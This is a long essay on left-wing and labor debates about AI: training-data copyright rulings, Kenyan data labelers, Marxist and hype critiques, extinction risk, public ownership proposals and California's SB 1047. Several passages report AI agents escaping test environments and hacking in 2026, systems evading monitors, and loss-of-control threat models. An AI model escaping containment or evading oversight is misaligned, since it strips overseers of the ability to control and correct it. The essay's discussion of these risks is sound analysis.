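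The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training. They kept any claims over what its models produce and over anything it did on or after August 25, 2025. They gave it no license for future training, but under Alsup's ruling Anthropic doesn't need one as long as it buys a copy of each book. That is very cheap for a company that can buy secondhand paperbacks in bulk. Anthropic paid for the way it got the books, but copying without consent, the second step of the enclosure argument, remains mostly lawful.

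Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, which a group of authors had brought against the owner of Facebook. Meta also won, but Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. He thought the authors lacked evidence that Meta's models would flood the market with competing books. Alsup had dismissed that worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write leads to more competing books. The judges' disagreement is about the fourth step of the enclosure argument, and it is partly a matter of fact. A model can produce thousands of books in a day, far more than a schoolchild will write in a lifetime. Future plaintiffs will have to show that readers will buy those books instead of ones written by people. Both judges ruled only on the evidence before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S.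 Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out.

The first appeals court to rule sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a small company that has since closed, had trained a legal search tool on material that included headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court opinions, from Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Ross had argued that it never showed the headnotes to users. The judges called its use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), because it was building a rival to Westlaw.

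Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, states his conclusion in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). He has a point about competition, but the judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. Ross's tool found passages in court opinions and didn't write anything. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the question of chatbots was still open in early November. Technology companies and publishers are now watching the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, which the technology industry's lobbyists seem to regard as the best chance yet to settle the matter (CCIA, *AI and Copyrights*, 2026).

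### The quarrel on the left

Few people on the left defend what the AI companies did. They disagree about whether copyright is a good weapon against it.

One side wants consent and payment. In 2023 the American illustrator Molly Crabapple, a socialist, organized an open letter that urged publishers not to use AI illustration and called the training of image generators "the greatest art heist in history". The case for a freelance illustrator is that she owns her drawings, somebody took them to build a machine that imitates them, and copyright is the only law that lets her object.

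Cory Doctorow, a Canadian novelist and technology activist, is as hostile to the AI companies as Crabapple is, but he opposes a new right to control the use of works in training. In a December 2025 speech, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, he argued that training consists of collecting works, measuring them and publishing the measurements. Search engines, linguists and archivists do the same things, he said, so a law against them would affect everybody.

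Doctorow also argues that artists have too little power to benefit from a new right. A handful of publishers, studios and record labels buy most creative work and write the contracts, so they will require artists to sign the right away as a condition of getting published or released. He compares this to giving more lunch money to a child whom bullies rob every day. Copyright has grown longer and broader for 40 years, he says, while the entertainment industry got richer and artists' share shrank. He would rather keep purely AI-made work out of copyright, so that studios that want to own a film still have to pay people. He would also give creative workers the right to bargain with a whole industry at once, as the Writers Guild does. Others on the left would go further and put the models into public ownership.

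Considerable evidence since 2023 supports Doctorow. Studios own the scripts of most Hollywood films and can license them for training without the writers' consent. Thomson Reuters, a multinational information company, won the first appeals ruling, and the employees who wrote its headnotes own no part of them. Restricting the use of summaries of public court opinions is also very close to what Boyle meant by enclosure. Library associations and the Internet Archive saw that danger and joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which supported Ross. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by the authors' group Authors Alliance, calls the result a disservice to fair use. It is also hard to check who profits from licensing because, as the British government found, there is too little public information about the deals.

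Those who want consent and payment have reasonable replies. The only large payment authors have received came from a copyright suit. Industry-wide bargaining is a good idea, but freelancers who set prices together risk violating American antitrust law, which Congress would have to change first. The Writers Guild has one of the strongest bargaining positions of any creative union, yet it went on strike and still failed to win a ban on training. Lawmakers can also exempt libraries and scholars without exempting OpenAI. Britain, for example, has allowed text and data analysis for non-commercial research since 2014.

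A right over training would probably help an illustrator or self-published novelist who has kept her copyrights, but it would do little for a session musician or staff writer whose employer owns the work. Some remedies would suit both camps. The British government now proposes to abolish a 1988 protection for works that a computer generates without a human author, which is roughly what Doctorow wants. Most people who answered the government's question on the subject supported abolition.

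Marx would probably have sided with neither. He thought small producers who owned their own tools belonged to the past, and trying to restore them would "decree universal mediocrity", a phrase he borrowed from another economist. His remedy for enclosure was common ownership of the land and the machines. The copyright campaigners have adopted his account of the harm, but the remedy they seek is closer to individual ownership.

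### The people who label the data

Training also depends on work that copyright doesn't protect. Companies hire people to label examples, rank a model's answers and mark violent or sexual material so that software can learn to block it. These workers agreed to the job and are paid for it, so enclosure describes their position less well. They resemble the people at the end of Marx's account of enclosure, who have only their labor to sell and must take the wage on offer.

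In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had hired an outsourcing company, Sama, to have workers in Kenya label passages describing child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Several workers told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally.

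Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta in Nairobi. In 2019 a moderator there, Daniel Motaung, led colleagues in threatening to strike over pay and conditions, and Sama dismissed him. In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation and laid off the Facebook team. On May 1 more than 150 people who had worked on AI or moderation for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union.

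The vote did not bring them a contract, and the dispute moved mostly to the courts. More than 180 former moderators sued Meta, Sama and the company that took over the work, alleging that they had been unlawfully dismissed and that anyone who had worked for Sama was blacklisted. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it had no business there and did not employ the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024, which meant the moderators could make Meta answer them in court. This was a real gain, because outsourcing works largely by shielding the client from workers' claims, but it came after they had lost their jobs. By the end of that year, a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

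### Butterick's longer fear

Matthew Butterick, an American lawyer, author, programmer and type designer, learned in 2022 that AI companies had trained on his work. He says he invented the first lawsuits against the practice, and he still represents plaintiffs in several. His 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism* is mostly about a much larger worry than copyright. It argues that AI could end liberal democracy in the United States by working exactly as its makers intend.

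Butterick starts with the political theorist Langdon Winner, who in 1980 described a mechanical tomato harvester developed at a California university. The machine worked well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs were lost. None of this required anyone to misuse the harvester. Butterick expects AI to do the same to people who think and write for a living.

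Butterick accepts the AI companies' promise that people will be better off materially. He thinks the companies will probably provide the "goodies", as he calls them, directly, as the owners of company towns once did. Americans would then depend on a few firms for things they used to get through wages or from the government. The government is not allowed to stop someone's unemployment check because she criticized it, but a private company could cut off a critic. Workers who had lost their jobs to these companies would also be unable to threaten them with a strike.

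Butterick uses oil states as a comparison. A government funded by oil doesn't need its citizens' taxes and tends to stop answering to them. Venezuela was a stable democracy for decades before this happened there. Norway fits the pattern less well, since Butterick admits that it is still a robust democracy. The problems he finds there, such as students dropping out and a less disciplined budget, are mild by comparison. Norway suggests that strong institutions and a public fund can prevent the outcome he fears, although he doubts that the United States could copy it.

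In the essay, Butterick calls the habit of discussing AI through science fiction the "Skynet fallacy", after the villain of the *Terminator* films. He compares literal extinction to a lightning strike and the loss of democracy to a cancer. On the control problem, he finds the safety researcher Stuart Russell's comparison of future humans to today's gorillas believable, but he thinks the slow loss of democracy is likelier because it requires neither a malfunction nor a villain.

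Butterick has a professional stake in people distrusting AI companies, and his description of AI's results so far as "middling" already looks dated. But better AI would strengthen his argument, while weakening the one about bad first drafts in Hollywood. His argument also puts him close to some people he might not expect, such as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The essay quotes Amodei, without naming him, as saying that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage "through creating economic value".

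### Why safety groups mostly stayed out

Safety organizations have had little part in the copyright fight, partly because of their threat model. None of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for a loss of control depends on whether anybody paid for the training data, so a fully licensed model could be just as dangerous.

Licensing is also a poor way to slow AI development. It raises the cost of training, which matters most to universities, nonprofits and small companies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the biggest settlement so far, and kept its models. A safety campaigner who wanted to slow the leading developers would have better tools, and one who wanted careful developers to win the race might see the lawsuits as a nuisance. Anthropic is also the AI company most closely tied to the safety community, which probably made some people less eager to take the authors' side,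 though this is hard to prove.

Since 2024 artists and safety groups have moved somewhat closer, mostly because artists have taken up the safety groups' concerns. SAG-AFTRA's support for the California bill was an early case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed it, and two months later he helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, which campaigns on consent and pay for training data as well as on jobs and deepfakes. Safety groups have been much slower to take up consent and pay.

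Disclosure of training data is one demand that could serve both creative workers and AI safety researchers. Authors need it to find out whether a company has used their books. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data, which made the model much harder to teach the subject later, even with long retraining on such texts. An outsider checking whether a developer had taken that precaution would also need to know what was in the data.

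## Left-wing writing on AI: who owns it, whether it works, whether it is dangerous

Butterick fears AI because he expects it to work, while Doctorow fears it because he expects it to fail after employers have fired people. Most left-wing writers on AI blame the same companies but are divided about the technology in much the same way. Some see it as Marx saw factory machinery, effective but in the wrong hands. Others, whose view prevailed in left-wing magazines for several years, think that AI is oversold and that talk of extinction helps sell it. A smaller group thinks competition for profit is pushing companies to build systems that nobody can control, a view close to that of the AI safety community.

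### Machinery owned by capital

Marx opened his chapter on machinery in *Capital* with John Stuart Mill's doubt that any mechanical invention had yet made anyone's daily work lighter. Marx replied that this had never been the aim. In his theory, a worker spends part of the day producing the equivalent of her wage and the rest producing value that her employer keeps. Machines make food and clothing cheaper, so a smaller part of the day covers the wage, and the employer gains even if the worker can buy as much as before.

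Marx argued that employers buy a machine only when it costs less than the wages it saves. He noted that English boat owners still sometimes used women instead of horses to haul canal boats, because the women were cheaper. He thought employers also wanted machines for control, and that one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely as weapons against workers' revolts. He wrote that a craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". He thought workers had needed time and experience to learn to fight the owners instead of breaking the machines.

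The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli applies this to computing in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced mathematical tables by dividing the work as in a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into numbers, and 60 to 80 people who needed little more than addition and subtraction did the rest. Charles Babbage then designed a calculating engine to replace that last group. Pasquinelli concludes that automatic calculation copied a division of labor rather than a brain, and that today's AI likewise captures what workers collectively know. His history is convincing on Babbage but fits neural networks less well, because their inventors did start from a model of nerve cells.

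In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the Canadian media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff expect AI to become a general condition of production, like roads or electricity, that every firm has to use. They also consider a machine that could do any job a person can. For Marx, only human labor creates new value, and they ask whether such a machine would break that rule, so that capital could keep growing with hardly any people involved. This is a socialist version of existential risk in which people become unneeded rather than dead, and it could happen without anyone losing control of the machine.

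Most writers in this tradition make a more modest claim. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles expects that AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, but that bosses will use it to make jobs less skilled and hold down pay. He rejects predictions of a jobs apocalypse and the temptation to smash machines, and he wants workers to fight for public control.

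Left-wing writers disagree about what public control would change. The economic historian Aaron Benanav set out a detailed plan in two essays in New Left Review. Democratic boards would decide investment by several criteria, such as ecology, good work, care and free time, instead of by profit alone. People would get non-tradable credits for their own consumption, while firms would use separate points that they could spend only on production. Firms would compete to meet the chosen goals but could not hoard their earnings.

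Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, thinks this plan still treats technology as a neutral tool that better managers could take over. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, he argues that today's language models are shaped by the firms that made them. The chat window, for example, was a product decision that encourages people to get attached. Nobody voted to make talking to bots part of daily life, and the habit is already changing what people think about writing, teaching and friendship. While an investment board tried to govern AI by society's values, AI would be changing those values. He thinks better voting procedures can't fix this.

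Morozov proposes many public experiments instead. A city might run open models trained on its own documents under rules set by residents, and artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. His criticism of Benanav is strong, because few people knew what they wanted from chatbots before they used them. But his remedy is weaker. He imagines the public projects alongside the corporate giants and offers no way to restrain those companies. He doesn't mention loss of control in the essay.

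*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, makes nearly the opposite case. It recommends separating the social questions from the technical ones to design reforms for each. Making companies pay their energy costs, taxing their profits and enforcing antitrust law would be worth doing whatever the technology. These reforms are easier to legislate than Morozov's program and are close to what unions ask for.

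### AI as an oversold product

Much of the theory behind the view that AI is mostly hype comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages until it can impersonate one of the people. When a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to send, because it has learned how words are used together without learning what they refer to.

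Bender concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning even in principle. In 2021 she, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called such systems "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. They also warned about energy use and about models that repeat the prejudices in their training text. Their paper has around 8,000 citations, according to *The left is missing out on AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Versions of the paper's central idea have appeared in The Nation, The New Republic, the New York Review of Books and n+1.

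In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna concluded that AI is a fraud that enriches its sellers. They predicted that it would make people's jobs much worse but not replace them. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), Bender still put “AI” in quotation marks and urged teachers and scholars to resist calls to use the technology.

In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow explains why investors would pay for a product that doesn't work. He says investors valued Amazon at $36 for each dollar of its earnings but Target, which they expected to grow slowly, at only $10. A technology company that already controls its market has little room to grow, and its share price collapses when investors notice. Facebook lost about $240 billion in value in one day in 2022 after reporting slightly slower growth than expected. So the big companies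 need one growth story after another, and AI followed cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

The story they tell with AI is about wages. Doctorow imagines a salesman who advises a hospital to fire nine-tenths of its radiologists, saving $20 million a year, and to pay the AI company half of that. The remaining radiologists must check the software's readings far too fast. People are bad at staying alert for rare events, so they will miss errors, and the hospital will blame whoever signed the diagnosis. Doctorow calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur" and a worker like these radiologists, who assists the machine, a "reverse centaur". His Amazon driver, whose van's cameras watch his eyes and mouth, is already a reverse centaur and resembles Marx's factory hands.

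### Extinction as advertising

Left-wing writers who see AI as only a word-guessing program usually explain its makers' repeated warnings that it could kill everybody as a way to attract investors. If a machine could end the world, the reasoning goes, it must be very powerful and therefore worth investing in. This explanation comes from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, who coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

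The British writer Richard Seymour made the argument most carefully in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He wrote it after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and a senior colleague there put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Seymour doesn't doubt that either man is sincere, but he thinks the fear helps justify the business, because if others will build AI anyway, careful people had better build it first. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way in 2015, when they set out to rival DeepMind, which Google had bought.

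He also attacks the theory behind the fear. Researchers say a model has a "goal" when they can predict its behavior by pretending it wants something. In his view, they then mistake the pretended goal for a real cause that can generate further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. He compares a language model to a thermostat and calls it a fixed function that has no inner life and doesn't persist over time.

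Most of this is a good warning about language, but it does little to show that AI is safe. A thermostat with a faulty sensor can burn down a house even though it has no desires, and a system that reliably evades its monitors is hard to control whether or not it has an inner life. The point about persistence is also out of date, since AI agents can keep notes and messages outside the model, as the agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 did. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objected to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human, but he still took the incidents very seriously.

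Doctorow has a different objection. In April 2026 he shared a stage in Montreal with Bengio, who argued that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI makes precautions necessary. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow (2026) compares this to Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He asks how anyone would know when the bet was lost, since companies have spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI without producing superintelligence and can always say they need to spend more.

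The question is fair to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whom he mocks for wanting ever more money and computing power, but it is a poor answer to Bengio. The $1.4 trillion was spent on building AI, while Bengio wants safeguards, which would cost far less and might slow the spending. Pascal's argument also depends on an infinite reward, which makes even a tiny probability large enough. A 10 percent chance of extinction would justify precautions without infinite stakes. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of Doctorow's 2026 book, cites the writer Ozy Brennan in pointing out that governments routinely prepare for risks of 1 percent.

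The marketing theory fails as a general account of where the fear comes from. Wiener warned about learning machines in 1960, before there was an AI industry to promote, and Bengio is campaigning for tighter control of the companies. But a company can exploit a well-founded fear to sell its products. Doctorow's own account of the incentives is a reason to discount what executives say about risk, whether they play it up or down.

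Doctorow said that the runaway artificial creatures he fears are corporations, which already exist. He ended by proposing that he and Bengio first build open alternatives to American technology platforms, since both want AI or other software built as an international public good. If an evil machine god still threatened afterward, he said, he would help fight it.

### A race for profit

Garrison Lovely, an American journalist, uses the same comparison to reach a different conclusion. His article "Can Humanity Survive AI?" was Jacobin's cover story in January 2024 and drew on conversations with about three dozen people. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely recounts that left-wing friends often told him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He didn't find this reassuring, because if corporations already pursue one aim at the expense of everything else and resist attempts to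 stop them, more capable agents that do the same should worry the left more.

He argues that companies are trying to buy an obedient AI that could do any job. It would be a capitalist's ideal employee because it would need no wages or bathroom breaks and would never join a union. A firm could run millions of copies, some of them doing AI research, and that research might then speed up until the systems far surpassed people. Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because people could be in the way of its goals, as an anthill is in the way of a dam.

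Competition makes this worse. Lovely argues that a dangerous model would be hard to unplug because it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. He also quotes people in the field who say they wouldn't mind AI succeeding humans, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has said that "we should not resist succession". Lovely thinks the division that matters is between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human, and that the quarrel between critics of present and future harms hides this division.

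In August 2026, One Thousand Means, a left-wing newsletter on AI governance, made the same case more sharply in *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously*. The essay treats the summer's hacking by AI agents as ordinary corporate negligence, noting that tools for monitoring what models do already existed and OpenAI had not used them. It argues that left-wing campaigns have concentrated on what goes into AI, such as data centers, and on particular uses, such as chatbot therapists, and have left the regulation of AI's capabilities to moderate technocrats.

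This is the left-wing position closest to that of the AI safety community. The author posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum popular in that community, to argue that safety campaigners underrate the left as an ally. Its weak point is the claim that profit causes the danger. The Soviet Union had no shareholders when it raced to build nuclear weapons or when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded. The author partly concedes this in a note to readers, writing that misaligned AI could come from a political failure to stop the race or from a purely technical failure, and that a democratically governed AI that was technically misaligned would still be "quite bad".

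### Can bosses replace people with something that doesn't work?

Writers who think AI is oversold are accused of inconsistency because they say both that AI can't do people's jobs and that bosses are using it to take them. Transformer's article calls the resulting picture "practically Cubist". It likens the left's insistence that AI "just" predicts the next word to the old conservative point that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the air. Both statements describe a mechanism and assume that it can't matter.

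Doctorow (2026), in *Model collapse*, separated the claim that AI can do a worker's job from the claim that a salesman can persuade her boss that it can. Only the second has to be true for her to lose the job. Investors don't have to believe AI can do the work either, as long as they believe that bosses will buy it.

This answer is logically sound, and some evidence supports it. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI models have improved greatly since, but the trial showed that even skilled users can misjudge a tool they use every day. Executives who don't use AI themselves could easily misjudge it more.

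The theory explains why an employer would fire people better than it explains why the firm wouldn't hire them back. A hospital with a useless diagnostic system should eventually notice, or lose patients to one that kept its radiologists. The theory works best where quality is hard to see or where someone other than the employer suffers from the errors. It fits the chatbot scripts that worried Hollywood's writers and the officials AFSCME describes as looking for an excuse to cut jobs. In a competitive business whose customers can tell good work from bad, the mistake should last no more than a few years, and by late 2026 employers had been buying these tools for nearly four years.

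### The evidence by late 2026

Claims that AI doesn't work can become outdated, so their dates matter. In the fall of 2025, n+1 thought that AI's improvement was already slowing and predicted that it would stall, but AI kept improving.

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, mostly in software, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

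Mathematics is an even harder test for the parrot theory, because a proof is either right or wrong however fluent it sounds. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July somebody using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 conjecture about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backward. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that nobody was likely to find it by brute force. The training data did not contain the counterexample, because no human had found it before.

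None of this settles whether a model understands anything, because Bender's claim is about the definition of meaning, which a proof can't refute. But her readers drew the practical conclusion that such systems can only rearrange what people have already written, which is no longer true.

Some caution about jobs is still reasonable. A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half of the tasks of that length, which few employers would tolerate in a person. Mathematics and programming are unusually easy to check, and METR's new tasks have checkable answers, whereas a lawyer's advice or a social worker's report has no automatic test. Doctorow's book, as Ethics Unwrapped recounts, cites a 2025 MIT study in which 95 percent of companies' AI projects had no measurable effect on profits. That result may have had as much to do with how badly companies adopted the tools as with the tools themselves,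 and the study predates most of the gains above.

In software, though, the claim that "AI can't do your job" is now probably wrong. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, begins with an engineer who has come to dread his colleagues' repeated question, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude then solves in minutes what would once have taken the team a long discussion. He has no complaint about the solution, but he minds that nobody treats him as an authority anymore. This is the problem Teles describes, and here it arises because the AI works.

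Several left-wing positions depend on the claim that AI doesn't work, and they fail with it. One is the hope that a bursting bubble will end the problem. Share prices may well crash, but the internet survived the dot-com crash, and a tool that proves theorems will survive a crash too. More seriously, Doctorow's plan for winning over the public also fails. He wants patients and customers to side with workers because AI's products will be worse and cost more, but he admits that if the software made radiology nearly free, many patients would wish the radiologists well and take the cheap scans.

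Suppose a radiologist checks 100 scans a day. If the software gets five wrong and she catches four, one patient a day goes home with a bad reading. If better software gets only one scan in a thousand wrong, it will make an error about once every ten working days, and she may well miss them all. Her job has become almost pointless, and the hospital can still blame her for the errors. But even if she catches none, there is only one bad reading every ten days instead of one a day. Doctorow's point about alertness still holds as a complaint about her work, and may even get stronger as the software improves, but it no longer gives patients a reason to take her side.

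Much of the other left-wing criticism still holds as AI improves, because it never depended on the software being bad. Drivers still have cameras pointed at their faces. The companies still have reasons to exaggerate, and the people who label the data are not paid more because the models got better. Doctorow often asks whom a machine serves and whom it is used against, and that question matters more if the machine works well. The argument from Marx also holds, since the factory machines he wrote about worked.

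The argument that extinction talk is only marketing has lost its main support, but not all of it. In his book, Doctorow says that adding computing power to a word-guesser won't produce a superintelligence any more than breeding horses will produce a locomotive. Evidence from 2026 shows that more computing power and changes in training have taken these systems much further than he expected. It doesn't show that they will exceed people at everything, or that they would be dangerous if they did.

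### The magazines in the autumn of 2026

Left-wing magazines mostly agreed about AI until the summer's incidents. *The Nation* had once compared what AI "knows" to what a calculator knows about adding two and three. On September 14, 2026, it published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which compared reports of escaped agents to cockroach sightings, because people who see one should assume there are more. Futrelle accepted that agents have no feelings but thought this made little difference to the danger. He advised being afraid and regulating aggressively.

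Jacobin published Seymour's article about the sales pitch two days after The Nation's article, and it also ran a reply to the whole school of thought, written by the socialist science writer Leigh Phillips. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, grants that the same industry had recently oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom had come to nothing. But he notes that there really is a wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He argues that many of those who are worried have nothing to sell, such as the governor of the Bank of England and the British government's AI Security Institute.

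A week after Seymour, Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that AI is already doing damage in fields such as health, education and war, so nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe. He blames hype for some of that damage, because people who believe it hand serious decisions to systems that aren't ready. This is a better use of the hype argument than calling extinction warnings a trick, because it identifies a harm that overselling causes and doesn't depend on AI remaining unreliable.

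Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, had asked on X how AI could possibly kill everyone and whether a robot would have to set up a secret laboratory. An article in his magazine, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, argued that companies shouldn't be allowed to make a product they think could wipe out humanity. It treated extinction as uncertain and other catastrophes as clear risks, and asked why private companies should hold such power. Readers can accept this argument whether they think the executives are lying about the danger or right about it.

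### Public shares and public laboratories

Nearly everyone in these debates wants to take power away from the companies, but few explain who should hold it instead. Bernie Sanders, a socialist US senator, has made the boldest specific proposal. One Thousand Means reports that he has called on the government to seize half the shares of the leading AI companies and put them in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, so that the public would receive half of the profits.

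Sanders also takes the safety warnings seriously. Besides his bill for a data center moratorium, he has asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules.

One Thousand Means objects that his two aims conflict. If AI dividends paid for social programs, politicians would depend on the industry and be less willing to slow it down. Norway, for example, manages its oil money as well as any country, and it still licenses companies to look for more oil.

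The conflict becomes more serious as the amount of money involved grows. If the fund owned half of a group of companies worth $4 trillion and paid out 4 percent of its holdings each year, it would distribute $80 billion, or about $235 per American. That is roughly 1 percent of federal spending, and Congress could give it up. If the companies grew to ten times that value, the payments would reach about $2,350 per person, and a pause would cost a family of four more than $9,000 a year. So the objection hardly matters while AI is only moderately useful, but it becomes serious when AI is powerful enough that people might urgently want to stop it.

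It applies to more than public shares, however. A government that taxed AI profits would face the same temptation, and so would a state that paid for retraining with the tax on AI contracts that Washington's unions have suggested. If AI replaced a large share of wages, income tax revenue would shrink and governments would need the companies' money whoever owned the shares. But governments can resist this dependence, as many have done by reducing smoking while collecting large sums from tobacco taxes.

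The newsletter's author would rather nationalize the laboratories. In the milder version, the government would have officials inside the companies who could stop dangerous work, an arrangement similar to its relationship with weapons contractors. In the stronger version, only a public laboratory could develop frontier models, under a charter that put public benefit before profit. The laboratory could pay data labelers a living wage, compensate people whose work it trained on, and build data centers only where the towns consent. The author also thinks the United States can't credibly negotiate a slowdown with China unless its government can control what American companies build.

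Skeptics ask whether the author really wants to give President Trump control of AI. The author replies that Trump already has a good deal of control through the military, the immigration authorities and executive orders, so the choice is between democratic institutions and the president alone. This is partly convincing as a description of 2026, but it doesn't show that a national laboratory would be more democratic. The author admits that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies, and that the plan might require adding justices to the Supreme Court.

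The essay claims that a large majority supports nationalization, but the polls it cites asked about other proposals. In one, 69 percent of Americans supported taking half of the AI companies' stock for the public. In another, 44 percent thought every citizen should own an equal share of AI and robots if they displaced vast numbers of workers. People may like receiving dividends without wanting the government to run the laboratories. But a government could stop a dangerous model by running the laboratories, not by paying dividends, which could make it reluctant to intervene.

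## California's safety bills and workplace bills, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the California legislature has passed bills that safety groups wanted and bills that unions wanted, and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, has decided whether each became law. That makes the state a good test of whether the two sides support each other's laws. Many of the leading AI companies are based there, and the unions are strong, so neither side could win easily. Bill numbers start with SB for bills introduced in the state Senate and AB for those introduced in the Assembly, the lower house.

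### SB 1047 and the actors' letter

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters caused by frontier models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million, along with models made by retraining a covered model on a large scale. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted in June that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's computing threshold.

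The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it in late August, would have put duties on developers at each stage:

- Before training, a developer had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol that an outsider could check.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so.
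- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The last of these is close to what Bengio and colleagues mean by loss of control. If a violation caused harm or created an imminent danger, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the penalty would be at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

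The bill's three sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, and Encode Justice, a youth group. The third, Economic Security California Action, mostly campaigns on incomes and corporate power, so the alliance extended beyond safety groups from the start.

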